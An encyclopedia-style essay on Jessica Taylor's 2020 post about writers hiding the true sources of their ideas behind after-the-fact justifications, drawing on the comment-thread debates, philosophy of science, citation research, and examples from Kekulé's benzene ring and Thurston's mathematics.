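# Jessica Taylor's "On Hiding the Source of Knowledge"

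## The post and the practice it describes

*On hiding the source of knowledge* (2020) is a short essay by Jessica Taylor about the difference between how people reach their ideas and how they defend them in print. A writer may come to a belief through a hunch, a meditation practice or a bad experience at work, then publish it with a proof and some academic references, without telling readers where it came from. Taylor thought this was a problem. Her subject is part of social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things together. Most of what people believe comes from other people's reports, so it matters what those reports include and leave out.

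Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her subjects include decision theory (the theory of rational choice), social epistemology and the foundations of mathematics. She published the essay on her blog and, under the user name jessicata, on LessWrong, a discussion site for people who want to reason better and who often call themselves rationalists.

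On GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, the post is dated 26 January 2020 and has 120 points from readers' votes and 40 comments. It was well received, though other posts that week did better. Wei Dai's question "Have epistemic conditions always been this bad?", for example, received 210 points and 106 comments. Taylor's post on consciousness from the day before received 51 points and 7 comments.

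Taylor begins by admitting that, although she usually writes for the public in a "modernist, skeptical, academic style", her ideas usually come "in part" from ways of thinking that people who write in that style find hard to describe or regard as illegitimate. She does not define "modernist", but the context suggests writing in which claims must rest on public, impersonal support such as argument, data and citation. She says only "in part", and does not claim that her published arguments are decoration or that she does without ordinary reasoning.

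### Eight kinds of source

Taylor lists eight such ways of thinking, with almost no explanation. The first is advanced introspection and self-therapy, including meditation and focusing. Focusing is a technique developed by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, who began research at the University of Chicago in 1953 on why therapy works for some patients and fails for others. He concluded that the difference lay in what patients did inwardly during the session. A person who is focusing attends, without judging, to a sense of some situation that they can't yet put into words, and tries out words until some fit. In a comment under the post, Taylor wrote that a person immediately learns only that "X resonated while Y didn't", and that learning anything more takes further checks.

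The next step is mathematical or analogical intuition, "applied everywhere with only spot checks" where a mathematician would want a proof. A good deal of the disagreement in the thread comes from the word "intuition". When the commenter Said Achmiz asked what Taylor meant by it, she gave the example of a chemist thinking about benzene, a molecule whose carbon atoms form a ring. The chemist can picture benzene, draw it, recognise a diagram of it, and say at once whether it contains a cycle. The intuition is the mental representation behind these abilities, connected to the rest of the mind and ready for quick use. She added later that an intuition in this sense has already passed some informal checks, for instance against memory and similar cases. Achmiz objected that people do not usually use the word this way, and another commenter, leggi, reserved it for something that "just comes to you".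 Gordon Seidoh Worley thought Taylor's usage was the normal one.

Identity hacking is a term that Taylor leaves undefined. It suggests deliberate changes to the sort of person one takes oneself to be, and her three examples fit that reading well enough:

- Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that starts from the character a person should have, where its rivals start from duties or from consequences.
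- Shadow-eating is more obscure. In Carl Jung's psychology the shadow is the part of the personality that people disown and tend to notice only in others. A personal blog, The Urban Mermaid's *Eating the Shadow* (2016), connects the phrase with the poet Robert Bly and recommends taking the disowned traits back in, by way of ritual, writing, conversation and grief. Taylor may have had this in mind, but she does not say so, and a stranger's blog is thin evidence for it.
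- Performativity theory goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people sometimes use words to do a thing and not to describe it: whoever says "I promise" has promised. Judith Butler later argued that gender, too, exists through repeated performance. "Applied" performativity theory would presumably mean becoming a certain kind of person by acting like one, though that is a guess.

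The next of the eight items is altered states of mind, "including psychotic and near-psychotic experiences". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations. Taylor doesn't comment on this item, and it is probably the one a writer would have most reason to hide.

Taylor pairs "advanced cynicism" with conflict theory, and includes under both the habit of generalising from personal experience. She doesn't define cynicism. On LessWrong, conflict theory has a specific meaning that comes from *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander took the distinction from a commenter called no_bear_so_low, and warned that he was massively oversimplifying it. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, where everyone wants the patient to recover and people disagree because the diagnosis is hard. Conflict theorists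 treat politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, in which debate settles little. A mistake theorist thinks it silly to complain about the billionaires behind a policy argument, since one should evaluate the argument and ignore who developed it, while a conflict theorist thinks the billionaires are the main thing to worry about. Taylor is concerned more with the experience behind an idea than with the interests behind it, but someone who has adopted conflict theory will already be in the habit of looking beyond the stated reasons.

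Taylor also lists political radicalism and cultural criticism, without naming a movement or author. The next item is Eastern mystical philosophy, especially Taoism, Buddhism and Tantra. Tantra is a group of Hindu and Buddhist traditions that use ritual, mantra and visualisation.

The list ends with literal belief in self-fulfilling prophecies and in "illegible spiritual phenomena". A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true at least partly because people believe it, as when depositors expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Sociologists have studied the effect since the 1920s, and it involves nothing supernatural. "Illegible" phenomena here are roughly those that an outsider cannot read or check. Taylor says she sometimes gives these beliefs a decision-theoretic or naturalistic interpretation, which would mean explaining them by the way expectations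 change choices, or by ordinary physical and psychological causes. She gives no example and does not say what the beliefs mean when she has no such interpretation.

The eight items on the list differ in kind. Meditation is a practice, Taoism a body of teaching, and near-psychosis a condition that people mostly do not choose. Mathematical intuition is hardly disreputable, since mathematicians use it every day and their colleagues object only when someone relies on it alone. Taylor never links an item on the list to an idea she got from it. The commenter gjm asked for three to five concrete cases, so that people could work out what different disclosure policies would mean for each, but she did not supply them in the thread. Readers therefore cannot tell how much any of the items contributed to her ideas.

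### Persons A and B

The one case Taylor describes involves other people, whom she doesn't name, and she recounts it from memory. Person A told her that person B had developed some ideas, then found academic sources that agreed with them, or at least seemed compatible, and cited those as the sources of the ideas in a blog post. A thought this was bad in an important way, because it hid where the ideas had come from and credited an academic system that had not produced them.

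B did something slightly different from what Taylor admits to. She writes in an academic manner and doesn't say where her ideas came from, while B, on A's account, gave a wrong origin. B could do so because writers use citations both to show where they got an idea and to point readers to support for it, and the form of a reference doesn't show which they intend. This is close to the reverse of plagiarism, since B gave credit away to people who had not earned it.

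How often this happens is hard to establish. David Hornbein wrote in the comments that he had heard enough people admit to it, and enough second-hand accounts he trusted, to think it "*extremely* common", and not only on blogs. He added that many readers had asked him to put academic citations in his own work without having any particular doubtful claim in mind. This is one person's impression, but it shows where some of the pressure comes from. If readers ask for references for their own sake, a writer will find some after the fact.

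### Source and justificatory chain

Taylor's central distinction, drawn from these cases, is between the source of an idea and its justificatory chain. The source is whatever led someone to the idea. The justificatory chain is the series of arguments, proofs and citations the writer offers a sceptical reader, and it does not have to depend on the source.

An example from arithmetic, which is not Taylor's, shows how different a proof can be from the source of the idea. The sums of the first few odd numbers are squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone might first see why by laying out pebbles. One pebble is a square of side one, three more placed around it in an L make a square of side two, and five more make a square of side three. That picture is the source. A textbook may well prove the rule by induction instead. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The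 next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *n* + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every *n*. The proof is correct but leaves out the picture, so a reader can check every step and still wonder how anyone thought of *n*².

If the chain is good enough to persuade people, the writer has little to gain by adding the source and may have something to lose. Taylor says the temptation to omit it is greatest when the source is embarrassing or has a bad reputation. The commenter romeostevensit offered another reason. Exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses worth testing, earns less prestige than confirmatory work, which tests them, so researchers have an incentive to write up the first as if it were the second. This incentive would apply even to researchers whose sources were respectable.

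Taylor does not object to the justifications themselves. Citing academics who agree helps readers who rely on peer review to decide what to believe. A rigorous proof can convince people who do not already share the intuition, and it provides another check on whether the intuition was right. Her complaint is that when a writer presents only the justification, readers may take it for a record of how the idea arose, and may suppose that they could do the same kind of work just by being sceptical academics.

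Philosophers of science have long made a similar distinction, though Taylor does not refer to them. In a passage from *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that Alan Richardson quotes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006), Hans Reichenbach distinguished between a "thinker's way of finding his theorem and his way of presenting it" to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, now the usual terms, and assigned only justification to epistemology. Karl Popper similarly wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, that how a new idea occurs to somebody may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". That opinion dominated the field for decades. Interest in discovery revived from the 1970s among philosophers who regarded it as a kind of reasoning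 that people can analyse and improve, even if no method guarantees a correct hypothesis.

Taylor draws nearly the same distinction as Reichenbach and Popper, but she uses it to ask what writers owe their readers. Reichenbach and Popper used it to separate the work of philosophers from that of psychologists, and a scientist could fully accept their distinction and still describe the pebbles in the introduction to a paper. In mathematics, the two issues tend to be treated as one in practice. Worley, who had worked as a mathematician, recalled in the comments that publications wanted authors to cut most of the explanation of how they had figured out a result. Worley had hated this because it made it harder for others to develop the intuitions they would need to follow the work.

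### Withheld sources and withheld reasons

Six months earlier Taylor had written about a different kind of concealment. Her post "The AI Timelines Scam", which Milan_Griffes (2019) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July 2019, dealt with an organisation that made a forecast about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and kept its reasons secret. A critical paraphrase of the case for such secrecy, in the same forum entry, runs as follows: other groups will build the technology soon and will not make it safe, so the careful people have to build it first, and they have to discuss strategy in private in case the others get ideas. (Taylor's doubts about rapid progress belong to their time. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, published in January 2026, marked one of her own forecasts from 2023 as false and wrote that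 she had underestimated language models.)

In the 2019 case, the public had a forecast but no argument for it, so nobody outside could judge whether it was any good. In the practice Taylor described in 2020, the public gets an argument, perhaps a sound one, but not the history of the idea. This second omission is much harder to notice. People who hear that the reasons for a forecast are secret know they are missing something, whereas B's readers saw academic citations and had no reason to suspect that the ideas had come from anywhere else.

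## What hiding the source costs readers

Readers who don't suspect that an idea came from somewhere other than its stated source can't allow for the difference. Taylor thinks that hiding the source harms them in four ways. They may misjudge how people do this kind of work, and they may credit a system that did not produce the idea. They may face claims that they could hardly have come up with or checked themselves. They also miss the intuition behind the idea, which Taylor considers valuable in itself. She spends only a few sentences on each harm and offers hardly any evidence, but the comments and the history of science and mathematics provide some.

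### Misjudging the method

Taylor understandably fears that readers would try to do what she does "just by being a skeptical academic." A published argument contains definitions, evidence and references, so readers naturally assume that the author began with the references and reasoned from there. Those who want to do similar work will then practise reading and criticism, and neglect what the author actually did. One commenter, ChristianKl, mentioned an expert violinist with thousands of hours of practice who has never read an academic paper about the violin. If that violinist wrote an essay on technique and added journal references afterwards, a student might go to the library instead of practising.

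In the comment about the prestige of confirmatory work, romeostevensit first said that "bounding the hypothesis space", or deciding which explanations to consider, is poorly understood. If researchers write up this exploratory stage as a test of a hypothesis they already had, beginners see many examples of testing a hypothesis and few of finding one. Worley's complaint about mathematics publications is a specific case. Worley saw something elegant in printing only the minimum, but thought it left readers unsure why a result might matter.

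The mathematician William Thurston gives a fuller example in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. As a graduate student he began proving major theorems about foliations, which are, roughly, ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the most important ones in what he called a conventional, formidable style. The papers gave his conclusions and top-level reasoning but explained little of the background, and most readers could not understand the hints of insight he included. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped studying it, although Thurston thought plenty of approachable problems remained.

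Taylor feared nearly the opposite mistake, that readers would think the work easier than it was. Thurston's readers apparently decided that they couldn't do it at all. Both groups would be judging the work from papers that left out most of the thinking. But Thurston also blamed the exodus on mathematicians wanting credit for theorems when he seemed to be taking all of it. His account is his own recollection, and it doesn't show how much of the exodus was due to the style of the papers.

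The commenter leggi was less worried, and thought the details hardly matter because other people will find their own way to discoveries. That may be true of experienced researchers, who know that published papers leave a lot out, but it's less convincing for a beginner who takes the paper as a description of how the work was done.

### Misplaced credit and one-sided search

Person A's objection to what B did was about credit, which readers use to decide whom to learn from and which institutions to support. If many writers do as B did, academic research will look more productive than it is, and B's actual method will look useless or won't be mentioned at all.

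Sociologists of science call part of this *rhetorical* citing. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) defines it as citing works to persuade readers, whether or not those works substantively influenced the author. It does not require close reading, or in extreme cases any reading. A paper is also likely to become more useful for persuading readers as more people cite it.

Hornbein's impression that the practice is "extremely common" is anecdotal, but there are better figures on a related question. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in papers they had published in 2015. The researchers rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2.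 They had found about 58% of the references before the project began or in its early stages, and the rest during analysis, writing or peer review. On average, they knew the references they found late less well and were less influenced by them.

The survey suggests that a reference list is a poor guide to where a paper came from, but its figures don't measure how many people do what B did. A reference with little influence can be honest, for instance when it gives context or names a work the author wants to criticise. The survey also covered only works in the reference lists, so it could not detect a conversation or a meditation retreat that the author never mentioned.

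From the same survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with 10,000 citations had a 20.6% chance of having had a major influence on the work that cited it, against 6.2% for a reference with a single citation. This complicates the suspicion that writers mostly cite famous work for show, although even famous papers usually had no major influence.

The commenter quanticle agreed with A that B had done something importantly bad, but disagreed about why. In quanticle's view, the fault was "bottom-line thinking", which means settling on a conclusion first, then collecting the evidence that supports it and discarding the evidence that doesn't. If B had surveyed all the evidence, including the evidence against the hunch, and still concluded that the hunch was right, quanticle saw no problem with B reporting the survey and mentioning the hunch only if asked.

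Taylor replied that the practice could be bad for both reasons, and that quanticle had given no argument against A's reason. She agreed that discarding contrary evidence is a fault, but pointed out that a person can also search for it and find none. She added that a writer may already know a claim by intuition, in which case the main problem left is proving it.

Taylor is right that the two faults are separate. B could have searched fairly and still misstated where the ideas came from, or been open about the hunch and then cited only the papers that agreed with it. But misstating the origin makes one-sided citation harder to catch. Readers who believe that five papers led B to an idea have little reason to ask how B chose them. If they know that B had the idea first and looked for papers later, they will want to know what else the search turned up. So even readers who care only about one-sided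 evidence have some reason to want to know whether the idea or the papers came first.

### Claims that readers could not have produced

Taylor also described readers surrounded by claims that come with various justifications, who would have great difficulty coming up with or checking similar claims. Even a reader who can check the proof on the page may not know how to approach the next problem.

The odd-number example from earlier shows this. A reader who has seen only the proof by induction can confirm that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². But that proof doesn't help the reader find the sum of the first *n* even numbers, because induction needs a formula to start from. Someone who has seen the pebbles can lay out two of them as a 1-by-2 rectangle, add four in an L to make a 2-by-3 rectangle, and add six more to make a 3-by-4 one. The sum must therefore be *n*(*n* + 1), which induction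 can then confirm.

The loss is larger for a group. In 2017, Taylor wrote about collective epistemology, or how a group forms and corrects its beliefs. Groups often defer to what she called a canonical perspective, a shared official view, such as a court verdict, that people follow partly because others do. A shared view helps people act together, but the information it depends on starts with individuals. If I see Bob steal my wallet, I know he did it before any court does. I can testify, and my friends can vouch for me, but others may not believe me. In the meantime, I would be foolish to leave my things near Bob just because no court has ruled against him.

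Taylor argued that people would have little need to act on private information if they could pool everything they knew instantly and honestly. In fact they communicate slowly, and some lie or deceive themselves. She compared this to the fog of war, in which a military unit has to act on what it can see before headquarters knows about it. She advised adding information and models to the shared view where possible, and continuing to use local knowledge that had not reached it.

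This argument fits hidden sources well, though Taylor does not apply it to them in the 2020 essay. B's published work could enter the shared view, but the actual source of the ideas stayed with B. Other people could repeat the conclusion but not extend it, and they had no record that B's way of working had ever succeeded. Disinformation makes this worse. Writers who can find respectable references for an idea after the fact can often find them for a false idea too, and readers who can't produce or test such claims themselves have little to judge by except how respectable the references look.

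Thurston described a slow version of this loss in mathematics. Mathematicians who talk to each other can keep a set of ideas alive for years, even though their papers differ from how they think. But newcomers take the papers more literally, and the formal machinery, which is easier to write down, gradually displaces the other ways of thinking. Thurston did not think the loss was total, because younger mathematicians keep rediscovering the insights.

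The argument has limits. A commenter on the 2017 post pointed out that someone in an ordinary trade can get by largely on received wisdom, while a researcher has to come up with things nobody else has. Hiding the source therefore does the most harm to people who need new ideas. Disclosing it doesn't always help the group, either. If a writer reports that an idea came from a near-psychotic episode, readers learn something about the idea's history, but most can't repeat the experience or tell how far to trust it.

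### The lost intuition

Finally, Taylor argues that knowing "X" in the abstract does not let someone quickly work out what follows from X in a real situation. That requires the intuition behind X, so an author who hides the intuition withholds something useful even if the claim is fully proved.

In reply, quanticle doubted that the intuition itself was valuable, citing August Kekulé, the German chemist who worked out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Quanticle asked what anyone could do with that, and whether chemists should take melatonin to have more vivid dreams. Taylor answered that if progress in chemistry required more insights like Kekulé's, then "yes, why not?" Her main answer, though, was that the intuition had become a representation of benzene that chemists now know intuitively, and that a chemist with only abstract knowledge of the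 structure would have trouble connecting it to a diagram.

Taylor's evidence was what chemists can do without effort, such as draw benzene or say whether it contains a cycle. She also quoted a LessWrong essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who could follow a physics textbook's derivation of the wave equation but could not see at a glance that the equation was true. He thought about it on and off for three days until it seemed embarrassingly obvious.

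The evidence for the benzene ring gives a better test than Taylor's question about cycles, which a student could answer from memory. By 1864, according to the historian of chemistry Alan Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, it was becoming clear that replacing one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms always gave a single compound, whereas replacing two generally gave three different ones, called isomers. Anyone who can picture a ring of six equal positions sees why. It makes no difference where the first replacement goes. The second can be next to it, two places away, or directly opposite, and going round the other way only repeats the first two cases. (The picture could also mislead. Kekulé drew alternating single and double bonds, which suggested that two neighbouring replacements might give slightly different compounds depending on the bond between them. In 1872 he proposed that the bonds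 rapidly change places.)

Achmiz thought this an odd use of "intuition" and found the essay harder to understand after Taylor explained what she meant. For leggi, the dream was an intuition, and the chemist's ability to recognise benzene was knowledge that came from one. Similarly, a person who picks up an instrument and plays it without training is using intuition, but someone who plays automatically after years of practice is not. Worley saw no need for the distinction and grouped together everything that isn't deliberate reasoning.

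The word "intuition" caused at least one misunderstanding. When Taylor suggested that intuition could justify more than 99 percent confidence, quanticle called this "religion, not rationality". Taylor asked what 15 × 5 was, and how rigorously quanticle had checked. Achmiz thought the word had caused the confusion, because such confidence would be unreasonable for a hunch but fine for an intuition in Taylor's sense.

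leggi's distinction also shows where Taylor's argument is weaker. Kekulé published his theory in 1865 but did not describe the daydream until 1890, at a celebration of the theory's twenty-fifth anniversary. Chemists still got the intuition and learned to think with the ring, because he gave them formulas and, from 1866, clearer diagrams. Hiding the pebbles would have kept the intuition from people, because the pebbles are both its source and the picture they need to think with.

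Taylor could reply that chemists still missed out on learning a method. She says very general sources are the most valuable, because they let people generate new intuitions. Kekulé seems to have thought so too. In the 1890 speech, quoted in Hafner's *August Kekule* (1979), he told his audience to "learn to dream", though he warned them not to publish their dreams before examining them critically. But one famous success is weak evidence for a method, since nobody counts the dreams that produced nothing useful. The story may also be inaccurate. Rocke is inclined to believe that Kekulé was sincere, but notes that his memory could have been wrong and that earlier ring-like drawings he knew may have prompted the image.

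Thurston's later career is better evidence that readers want the intuition. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to put his real thoughts into his lecture notes, which he eventually sent to about 1,200 people. He concentrated on explaining ways of thinking and was slow to publish proofs, and this time the field thrived. He concluded that mathematicians had most wanted to learn how he thought. The notes took hard work to understand, and some readers reported that their seminars spent three weeks on the details of a single passage. He had also left theorems for others to prove, so the notes don't explain all of the field's success.

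The commenter johnswentworth expected ideas from Taylor's stranger sources, such as mystical philosophy and political conflict, to be not very useful even when true, because they would lack correct "gears", the working parts that show how a model produces its results. In reply, romeostevensit suggested thinking in terms of black boxes, parts that people use without looking inside. Every model contains some, and the larger they are, the harder the model is to pass on.

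## Whether the source matters once a claim has been tested

Readers who want to extend an idea, or to learn how its author works, have good reasons to want its source. Taylor thinks that readers who only want to know whether the idea is true often need the source too, because it was "the original reason for privileging the hypothesis". These readers may not need it if the published argument is good. But she says many claims have some rational support, though not enough for belief unless one also knows something about where they came from. Her view caused the main disagreement in the comments.

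### Why this hypothesis and not another

"Privileging the hypothesis" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase. In his 2009 essay of that name, he imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests investigating Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. If an informant tipped off the detective, the tip may be worth following up even though no court would admit it. If not, the police have no reason to single out Snodgrass, and any later clue that happens to fit him, such as brown hair, will look far more incriminating than it is.

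Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example in which one box in a billion contains a diamond and each detector reading provides one bit of evidence, enough to halve the number of likely boxes. It takes 27 bits to get down to about ten boxes and only four more to have better than even odds of choosing the right one, so most of the evidence goes into deciding which few boxes to consider.

In these terms, the source of an idea is whatever narrowed the possibilities down to it, and the stated justification may contain only the last few bits of evidence. A reader who sees five supporting papers can't tell whether the author had strong private reasons to consider the idea or picked it the way the detective picked Snodgrass. But knowing the source helps only if the source had some connection with the truth. Reporting that an idea came in a trance explains why the writer considered it but doesn't yet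 give anyone else a reason to consider it.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1921, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). He wrote that when people propose a hypothesis before seeing the data, they usually have some grounds for it in what they already know, and these grounds make the hypothesis stronger. If it was "merely a guess", proposing it early adds nothing. On this view, readers need to know the grounds, and how someone came up with the idea is useful only as a clue to them.

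### Weak and decisive evidence

The commenter quanticle thought that where an idea comes from, whether a dream, an LSD trip or a literature review, is "far less important than actually doing the work" of confirming or disproving it. Quanticle saw no risk in hiding the origin of an idea that experiments had confirmed, and no benefit in disclosing the origin of an unconfirmed one. This view is close to Popper's and is fairly modern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon and Newton thought that reaching a proposition by a proper method helped to establish it. The opposite view spread in the nineteenth century, when it became more common to judge hypotheses by testing their consequences.

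An example with invented numbers shows where quanticle is right. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a writer supports a claim with citations they could have found almost as easily for a false one, so the ratio is 1.5. If 1% of the ideas from the writer's source are true, the citations raise the odds from 1:99 to 1.5:99, or about 1.5%. If 30% are true, they raise the odds from 30:70 to 45:70, or about 39%. The table adds two stronger kinds of evidence.

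| Published evidence | Likelihood ratio | If 1% of the source's ideas are true | If 30% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily found citations | 1.5 | 1.5% | 39% |
| A fairly good study | 15 | 13% | 87% |
| A decisive test | 10,000 | 99% | 99.98% |

The source hardly matters once a claim has been decisively tested. When the support is easily found citations, the source matters far more than the citations do. The source makes the largest difference in the middle row, where the same study leaves one claim probably false and the other probably true. So quanticle is right about confirmed ideas but wrong about unconfirmed ones, for which knowing the source can help a lot.

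Nobody knows these percentages for meditation or Taoism. A reader who learns that an idea came from a near-psychotic episode has to guess, and will probably guess low. A low guess is fair if such ideas usually fail, but it also gives writers a reason to hide where their ideas came from.

The history of benzene supports quanticle's view of confirmed ideas. Rocke explains that a chemist could draw more than 200 structures for a molecule with six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. In 1861 and 1862 chemists also wrongly believed that benzene came in two forms and that a related compound had only five carbons. Rocke thinks these errors would have ruled out a ring hypothesis. Other chemists had corrected them by 1864, and when Kekulé published his theory the next year, he could argue for it from the evidence. Nearly all his colleagues welcomed it without knowing about the daydream. Anyone who had heard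 about the daydream in 1862, when Kekulé apparently had it, would still have had good reason to reject the ring.

### Tests that depend on the history of the claim

The calculation treats the source and the test as separate, but readers sometimes need to know a claim's history to judge how strong the test was. *How much can we learn from other people's guesses?* gives the example of hypothetical economists who find that people whose third-grade teacher was named Margaret earn $1,000 a year more than others. The result has a p-value of 0.001, meaning a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in a thousand tries if the name made no difference. If the economists chose this hypothesis in advance and tested nothing else, the post's author would be inclined to believe them. If they tried 10,000 associations, they should expect about ten results like this by chance.

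The figures for the Margarets are the same either way. The post argues that the choice of hypothesis is itself evidence, because researchers who pick one idea out of 10,000 probably have a reason. By its rough calculation, even a 10% chance that their hunches track real effects moderately well makes a very large effect about a hundred times more probable. The author isn't sure the example holds up, and warns that writers could easily exploit such reasoning, since anyone can say they always thought X was likely.

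Maher (1988) makes a similar point with a thought experiment in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 coin tosses, repeats the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have claimed the same 100 results, and the first 99 are correct in each case. Yet the people Maher asked gave the first person's final prediction a probability of about one half and the second person's a probability near one. The second person could not plausibly have guessed 99 tosses by luck, so they must have some reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is.

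Maher thinks that scientists reason like this too. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev used gaps in his periodic table to predict three undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after two of the elements were found they expected to find the third, although the table had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Looking for numerical patterns among the elements had until then had a poor reputation. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Mendeleyev's success made the method respectable, and physicists later used it on subatomic particles. If he had hidden the method and justified his predictions some other way, the method would have got none of the credit. Taylor's stranger sources likewise can't earn a good or bad reputation while nobody knows which ideas came from them.

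How someone arrived at a claim matters less when readers can assess the claim directly. In Marc Lange's version of the example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then makes little difference whether someone predicted the sequence or watched it, because the pattern is obvious. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober similarly argue that if scientists can compare two theories directly for fit and simplicity, they learn nothing more from how each theorist worked. If they can't, knowing that one theorist predicted the data and the other fitted a theory to it may help them choose. Readers of a blog post about politics or psychology usually can't make that comparison either.

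### Ideas and knowledge

The commenter gjm noticed that Taylor begins her post with how she comes up with ideas but soon writes about hiding where "knowledge" came from. gjm considered it "100% unproblematic" to get ideas from focusing, Taoism or near-psychotic experiences, and "100% problematic" to call the results knowledge without firmer evidence. leggi suggested changing the title to "on hiding the source of ideas".

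ChristianKl replied to gjm that practice gives an expert violinist knowledge as well as ideas, though it is *metis*, practical knowledge that is hard to pass on in words. ChristianKl suggested that Taylor's practices might produce something similar. gjm agreed that the violinist knows how to play, but thought a mathematician was a closer comparison. gjm said that Terence Tao, given 15 seconds to judge a complicated statement about differential equations, would be right much more often than gjm would, but would still call his answer a hunch.

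gjm allowed a possible exception for things inside one's own body. People know whether they have toothache, and perhaps training could make them equally aware of their level of cortisol, a hormone connected with stress. ChristianKl thought that such a person might notice hundreds of times what raised their cortisol, and so learn something useful about stress. gjm's answer was that they wouldn't yet know that what they were sensing *was* cortisol. They would have to write down their estimates, measure the hormone in blood samples and compare the two. If the estimates were accurate, the inner sense would become a source of knowledge, but only by passing the kind of test that gjm took Taylor to be complaining about.

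ChristianKl also suggested that the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who argued that willpower depends on blood glucose, would have found out he was wrong if he had worn a glucose monitor. This example supports gjm's position more than ChristianKl's, because the monitor is a measuring instrument.

Research on meditation somewhat supports gjm's caution. Meditators often report being more aware of their bodies, but *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* describes a study in which people with more than 15 years of formal practice were no better than non-meditators at detecting their own heartbeat. *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation on interoceptive sensitivity* reports the same result for long-term meditators and people who had taken a mindfulness course. It notes that these practices don't emphasise the heartbeat, so the test may miss whatever they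 do train.

Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, found evidence on the other side. They asked meditators to rate the sensitivity of 20 parts of the body, and those with more experience gave more accurate ratings. However, they judged accuracy against average measurements from earlier research and did not measure each participant's own skin. None of these studies tested anyone's sense of cortisol, but they suggest that a person can feel more perceptive without being so.

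ChristianKl argued more convincingly that in fields such as theory of mind, nobody can verify claims to the standard of physics, and careful introspection may be one of the better tools available. gjm preferred to claim less knowledge in such fields, because otherwise people would start treating intuitions that most of their colleagues share as experimental results. Taylor accepted much of this, and her remark about how little focusing reveals without further checks came in this exchange.

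### Confidence without formal checks

Taylor and quanticle argued at more length about how confident someone can be before making such checks. Taylor had asked about 15 × 5 because people are sure of the answer almost at once. But quanticle had used a calculator, and also remembered doing the calculation before. Quanticle added that a proof can settle a calculation, but the structure of benzene has to be observed. Taylor conceded that 99% confidence was "probably too high" for benzene, and for most scientific hypotheses that don't follow from established ones.

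She thought Einstein might be a counterexample, since he was confident in general relativity before astronomers had tested its prediction about starlight. As in the argument about the diamond, anyone with enough evidence to pick out the right equations from all the possible ones probably has almost enough to be sure of them. Quanticle replied that people admire Einstein's confidence only because he turned out to be right. If the observations had contradicted his prediction, he would be "just another kook" with some interesting mathematics.

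Taylor then turned to ordinary facts, such as whether Asia is larger than Australia. Quanticle was sure of this only from having seen many maps, and would be much less sure whether the British Isles are larger than the main islands of Japan. Taylor answered that looking at maps is an informal check, in which people compare the areas by eye and trust that the maps are accurate. She also said that she does look before crossing a road, but if she thought she had more than a 1% chance of being hit, she would avoid roads much more than she does. Quanticle agreed that no check is fully reliable, but denied that this makes checking the same as not checking.

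By the end, Taylor and Quanticle disagreed less than they seemed to. Taylor thought an intuition, in her sense, can be evidence for the person who has it if such intuitions tend to be right, which people can find out from past cases. But the informal checks behind it won't convince a sceptic, so "I intuitively believe this" is not an argument. Quanticle thought sceptics were right to remain unconvinced, because people deceive themselves easily.

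Taylor may have conceded too much here. An intuition can be evidence for other people too, if they know how often the person who has it has been right. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, a post about the use of intuitions in philosophy, gives the example of a chess player who feels that a position favours white. This feeling is weak evidence if the player is a beginner, but strong evidence if the player is a grandmaster who has analysed many positions and learned from winning and losing.

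### Doubts about Taylor's sources

Testing a claim doesn't fully answer John Wentworth's doubt that mystical and political sources produce useful models. A claim may pass every test without explaining how something works or what would happen if conditions changed. But Wentworth was stating an expectation and gave no examples.

Two well-known counterexamples involve dreams. According to Hektoen International (2023), the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan told a friend that the goddess Namagiri gave him mathematical insights in dreams. The same article says that in 1920 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi dreamt of an experiment to show that nerves act on the heart by releasing a chemical. He later thought he was lucky to have acted on the hunch immediately, without stopping to think. About 35 years after the dream, he came across his own 1918 paper, which used a similar method for another purpose,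 and concluded that the dream had combined this method with a hypothesis from 1903.

If Loewi was right, calling his source "a dream" leaves out much of it, including his years of work in physiology. Ramanujan, too, knew a lot of mathematics. Wentworth could accept both stories and still doubt that mysticism would help someone without that kind of background, or that it would help in a subject like politics, where mistakes are harder to catch.

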